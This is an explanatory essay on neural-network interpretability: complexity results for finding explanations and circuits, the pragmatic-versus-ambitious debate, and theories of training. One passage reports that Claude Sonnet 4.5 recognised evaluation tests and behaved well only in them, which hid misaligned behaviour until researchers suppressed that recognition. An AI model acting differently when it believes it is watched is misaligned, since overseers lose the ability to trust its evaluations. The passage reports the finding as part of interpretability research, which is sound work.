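Even in this example, some facts have short explanations. If the first row is random, every later cell is 1 exactly half the time. This is because changing the leftmost cell in the first row that can affect a given later cell always changes that later cell. The possible first rows therefore form pairs that differ only in that leftmost cell, and the later cell is 1 for exactly one row in each pair. So irreducibility is a serious obstacle to explaining individual outputs, but it may not prevent us from explaining a network's accuracy.

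Ayonrinde and Jaburi also give a reason to think that trained networks are at least partly reducible. A network that does well on new data must have learned some regularity, which we can describe more briefly than the data.

But a network could learn thousands of small, unrelated regularities. Ayonrinde and Jaburi concede that some networks may have memorised certain answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". A long list of rules could be a good explanation of such a network in Christiano's sense, but it would be little use to a person.

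Whether a list like this would refute the weak form of Explanatory Optimism depends on how often the network uses each rule. Suppose it has 1,000 rules and exactly one applies to each input. If all are equally common, someone who learns 100 of them can explain 10% of the outputs. If the second most common rule applies half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on, the 100 most common rules explain 69%. Word frequencies in human languages roughly follow the second pattern, so it is plausible for a language model's rules, but nobody has counted the rules in one.

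Some evidence suggests that what networks learn is not arbitrary. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review studies in which networks with different designs and training data formed similar internal representations. The similarity grew as the networks got larger and better, and appeared even between language models and vision models. But two networks could also form similar representations by learning the same thousand unrelated rules, if those rules hold in both datasets. Simon and colleagues add that the apparent convergence depends heavily on how researchers measure similarity.

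### How hard are they to find?

Theorists have used computational complexity theory to study how much computation it takes to find explanations. They usually call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but most experts believe that no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one. They believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete and #P-complete problems are harder still.

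*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) uses these categories to define "more interpretable". One class of models is more interpretable than another, for a given question, if answering that question is in an easier category for the first class. The paper compares three classes, all with inputs and outputs of 0 or 1: perceptrons, which are single units with a threshold; decision diagrams, which are like decision trees except that their branches can rejoin; and networks with ReLU units.

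| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest number of inputs we must change to reverse the output? | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that guarantees the output? | NP-complete | Polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| If we fix some inputs, how many settings of the others give 1? | Polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

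The first two questions are easy for a perceptron because we can rank its inputs by importance. Suppose a perceptron outputs 1 when 5x₁ + 3x₂ + x₃ is at least 7. If all three inputs are 1, the total is 9, so the output is 1. Changing the most important input, x₁, to 0 lowers the total to 4 and reverses the output, so one change is enough. The two most important inputs, x₁ and x₂, together contribute 8, so they guarantee the output whatever x₃ is.

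The XOR network has no such ranking, because raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output if x₂ is 0 and lowers it if x₂ is 1. ReLU units can also act as logic gates. For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(1 − x) is NOT, and ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), the formula for h₂ in the XOR network, is AND. Any logic puzzle can therefore be turned into a network. A method that always answered these questions quickly for networks would also solve the puzzles quickly.

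Barceló and colleagues also studied whether deeper networks are harder to explain. The usual complexity classes can't show a difference, because the questions are already hard for networks with only a few layers. Using a finer classification, they proved that the first question is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, assuming an unproved conjecture of a standard kind and weights of limited precision.

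This definition of "highly explanatory" is precise and not trivially satisfied, but it ranks classes of models, not individual models. The XOR network belongs to the hardest class, although anyone can answer all three questions about it in a minute. A decision tree with a million branches belongs to an easier class, because the theory measures time relative to the size of the model. The ranking also depends on the question, since perceptrons do better than decision diagrams on the second question and worse on the third. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and do not present their notion as definitive.

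In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) asked how hard it is to find circuits inside a network. In a typical problem, we are given a network, one input and a number u, and must find a circuit of at most u neurons that, on its own, gives the same output as the whole network for that input. A network with 1,000 neurons has about 2.6 × 10²³ sets of 10 neurons, so we can't try them all.

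Adolfi and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-complete. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, the problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. It remains hard for shallow networks, and even if the circuit can be slightly larger than the smallest one. Adolfi and colleagues think the gap between the one-input and all-input problems partly explains why circuits that seem faithful in tests often fail on other inputs.

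Some less demanding searches are tractable. One is to find neurons that are active for every example in one list and inactive for every example in another. Another is to find what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which gives the right output and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary. We can find one by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The rest of the circuit may include many unnecessary neurons. A popular automated method removes components in a similar way, which may be why it gives interesting results but often returns circuits with unnecessary parts.

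Unless widely held conjectures are false, these theorems rule out a fast method that always finds the smallest circuit in every network. They do not show that the networks people train are hard to explain, because the proofs use networks that encode difficult puzzles, and training may rarely produce anything similar. Adolfi and colleagues suggest translating some circuit problems into logic puzzles, which existing programs can often solve even when the puzzles are very large. Training is a precedent for solving a hard problem well enough in practice. Computer scientists have known since the late 1980s that finding the weights that best fit a dataset is NP-hard in general, but engineers routinely find weights that are good enough.

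A good explanation also does not have to be the smallest. Still, Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far suggests that trained networks lack a structure that would make circuit-finding easy in general, since existing methods often give conflicting or unfaithful results. A better method than those tried so far could overturn that conclusion.

Christiano's second bet is that explaining an interesting phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Training finds much more complicated ones automatically, so perhaps a similar automatic search could find their explanations. Christiano calls this bet much riskier than the first and puts its chances at "less than 50-50".

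The history of mathematics supports the bet better if we don't require proof. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured, in modern terms, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Given how common primes are, an even number near a million should be such a sum in thousands of ways, so it would be very surprising if it had none. This explains why nobody finds exceptions, and it is far easier to find than a proof. ARC's experience with networks is less encouraging. Training the 432-weight network was routine, but ARC could not fully explain it. This is only weak evidence against the bet, because ARC worked largely by hand and the bet is about automatic search.

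Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes ARC's researchers obsolete. Those goals include automatically finding explanations for models trained on real-world data, and using them to answer questions that sampling cannot. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, ARC may well find out within 6 to 12 months.

### What researchers now aim for

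Many interpretability researchers have stopped aiming for complete explanations. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. Nanda had been moving in this direction for some time. In a July 2025 interview with him, the podcast host Robert Wiblin summarised the new hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time and using other techniques to fill the gaps.

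Nanda and colleagues list several obstacles to complete explanations:

- Networks store many features in overlapping patterns of activation, sometimes spread over several layers.
- When researchers disable one part of a network, other parts often compensate, so interventions give misleading results.
- Sparse autoencoders reproduce a network's activations with a significant error that shows no sign of disappearing.
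- Modern systems generate long texts and use outside tools, so a single pass through the network is only a small part of what they do.

The last obstacle would remain even if the others were overcome. Ayonrinde and Jaburi similarly note that an explanation of a network may not explain a system that contains it, just as studying one bird may not explain a flock.

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and concluded that it had measured progress badly. It had tried to reduce the autoencoders' error without knowing how small the error needed to be. The team learned more from practical tests. For example, it had predicted that classifiers based on a few autoencoder features would work better on unfamiliar data, and testing showed that this was mostly false. The team now recommends judging all interpretability research by such tests, which it calls proxy tasks. One proxy task is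 to discover a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model.

Their main example is a test of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because it had become good at recognising tests and behaving well in them. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing the model's activations on just two prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

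This result was valuable, but it required very little understanding of the model, so it doesn't show that anyone had a good explanation. We learn that changing the activations in this way changes the behaviour, but not how the model recognises a test or how that recognition affects its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to verify whether such a change comes from suppressing the recognition or from a side effect. A proxy task can measure how useful an explanation is, but people can also succeed at one without an explanation.

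In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025) replies that the original goal of fully understanding networks is still worth pursuing. Gao's main evidence is that researchers keep finding simpler circuits that are faithful to the network. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which Gao co-wrote, describes circuits that people can understand down to the individual connections. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* adds that larger and sparser models could be more capable and also have simpler circuits.

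This shows that at least some language models contain circuits that people can fully understand, which is an encouraging sign that explanations of large networks exist. But the tasks were simple, a circuit from a specially trained model does not explain an ordinary one, and this kind of training is still too expensive for the most capable models.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than about what to work on. Nanda and colleagues say that ambitious research is not useless and could succeed with more time, but that an additional researcher will probably achieve more with practical tests. One commenter on their post objects that researchers can rarely justify the most important discoveries in advance, and asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict what their theories would be good for. Another commenter, a long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability, welcomed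 the change and called it foreseeable.

By late 2026 the field had not returned to a single goal. The survey by Barez and colleagues treats the pragmatic and ambitious programmes as two of six. The other four study how networks develop during training, trace the causes of behaviour over time, have models interpret themselves, and automate the research. Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between models' abilities and our understanding of them may widen as models grow. In a simple example from Christiano, anyone can run GPT-5.6 to measure how often it solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can deduce that rate from how the model works.

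### Explaining training instead

Another option is to explain how training produces a network and give up on explaining its weights. Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording argued for this in 2019 in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* They pointed out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that this code is much easier to understand than the trained network's millions of weights. They suggested that the same may be true of brains, so neuroscientists should pay more attention to learning and development.

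Simon and colleagues argue that a scientific theory of training is emerging, and propose calling it "learning mechanics". They compare its role in understanding networks to that of physics in understanding living things, and the role of mechanistic interpretability to that of biology. The theory would predict averages and broad trends in training rather than describe every weight.

Part of this theory comes from networks simple enough to solve exactly, such as networks with no ReLUs. Take one with two weights in a row, so that its output is w₁w₂x, and train it to multiply its input by a positive number s. The loss is ½(s − w₁w₂)². If the weights start out equal and training takes very small steps, their product u = w₁w₂ changes at the rate

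du/dt = 2u(s − u)

When u is close to 0, the rate is also close to 0, so u grows slowly at first. Then u rises quickly and levels off near s. Starting from 0.001, u takes about 3.5 units of time to get halfway to s when s is 1, but only 1.9 when s is 2. The same mathematics explains why larger networks of this kind learn strong patterns in the data before weak ones, and why training can seem to make no progress and then improve suddenly.

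Other results already help engineers choose the learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each training step. In a network set up the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider. Theorists worked out how to rescale the network so that the best rate stays nearly constant, so engineers can now find it on a small network and use it for a large one. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully account for how well this works. They also say that predicting from first principles how fast a model's loss will fall as the model grows is still an unsolved problem.

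Even a complete theory of this kind would explain something different from what most of the proposals for "highly explanatory" address. It could explain why networks trained in a certain way learn certain things, and in what order, but not why a network recommended a biopsy for a particular patient. Simon and colleagues accept that learning mechanics will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself, and expect mechanistic interpretability to answer them. They hope to help that field by defining terms such as "feature" exactly and establishing when common assumptions hold, such as the assumption that features correspond to directions in a network's activations.

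The shortness of the training code is also misleading, because most of what a network learns comes from its data. A few hundred lines of code may define a language model, but its training text can run to trillions of words. Two models trained with the same code on different data can give completely different answers, so the code alone can't explain the answers of either. We would also need a short account of the patterns in the data, and Simon and colleagues list this among the open problems too.
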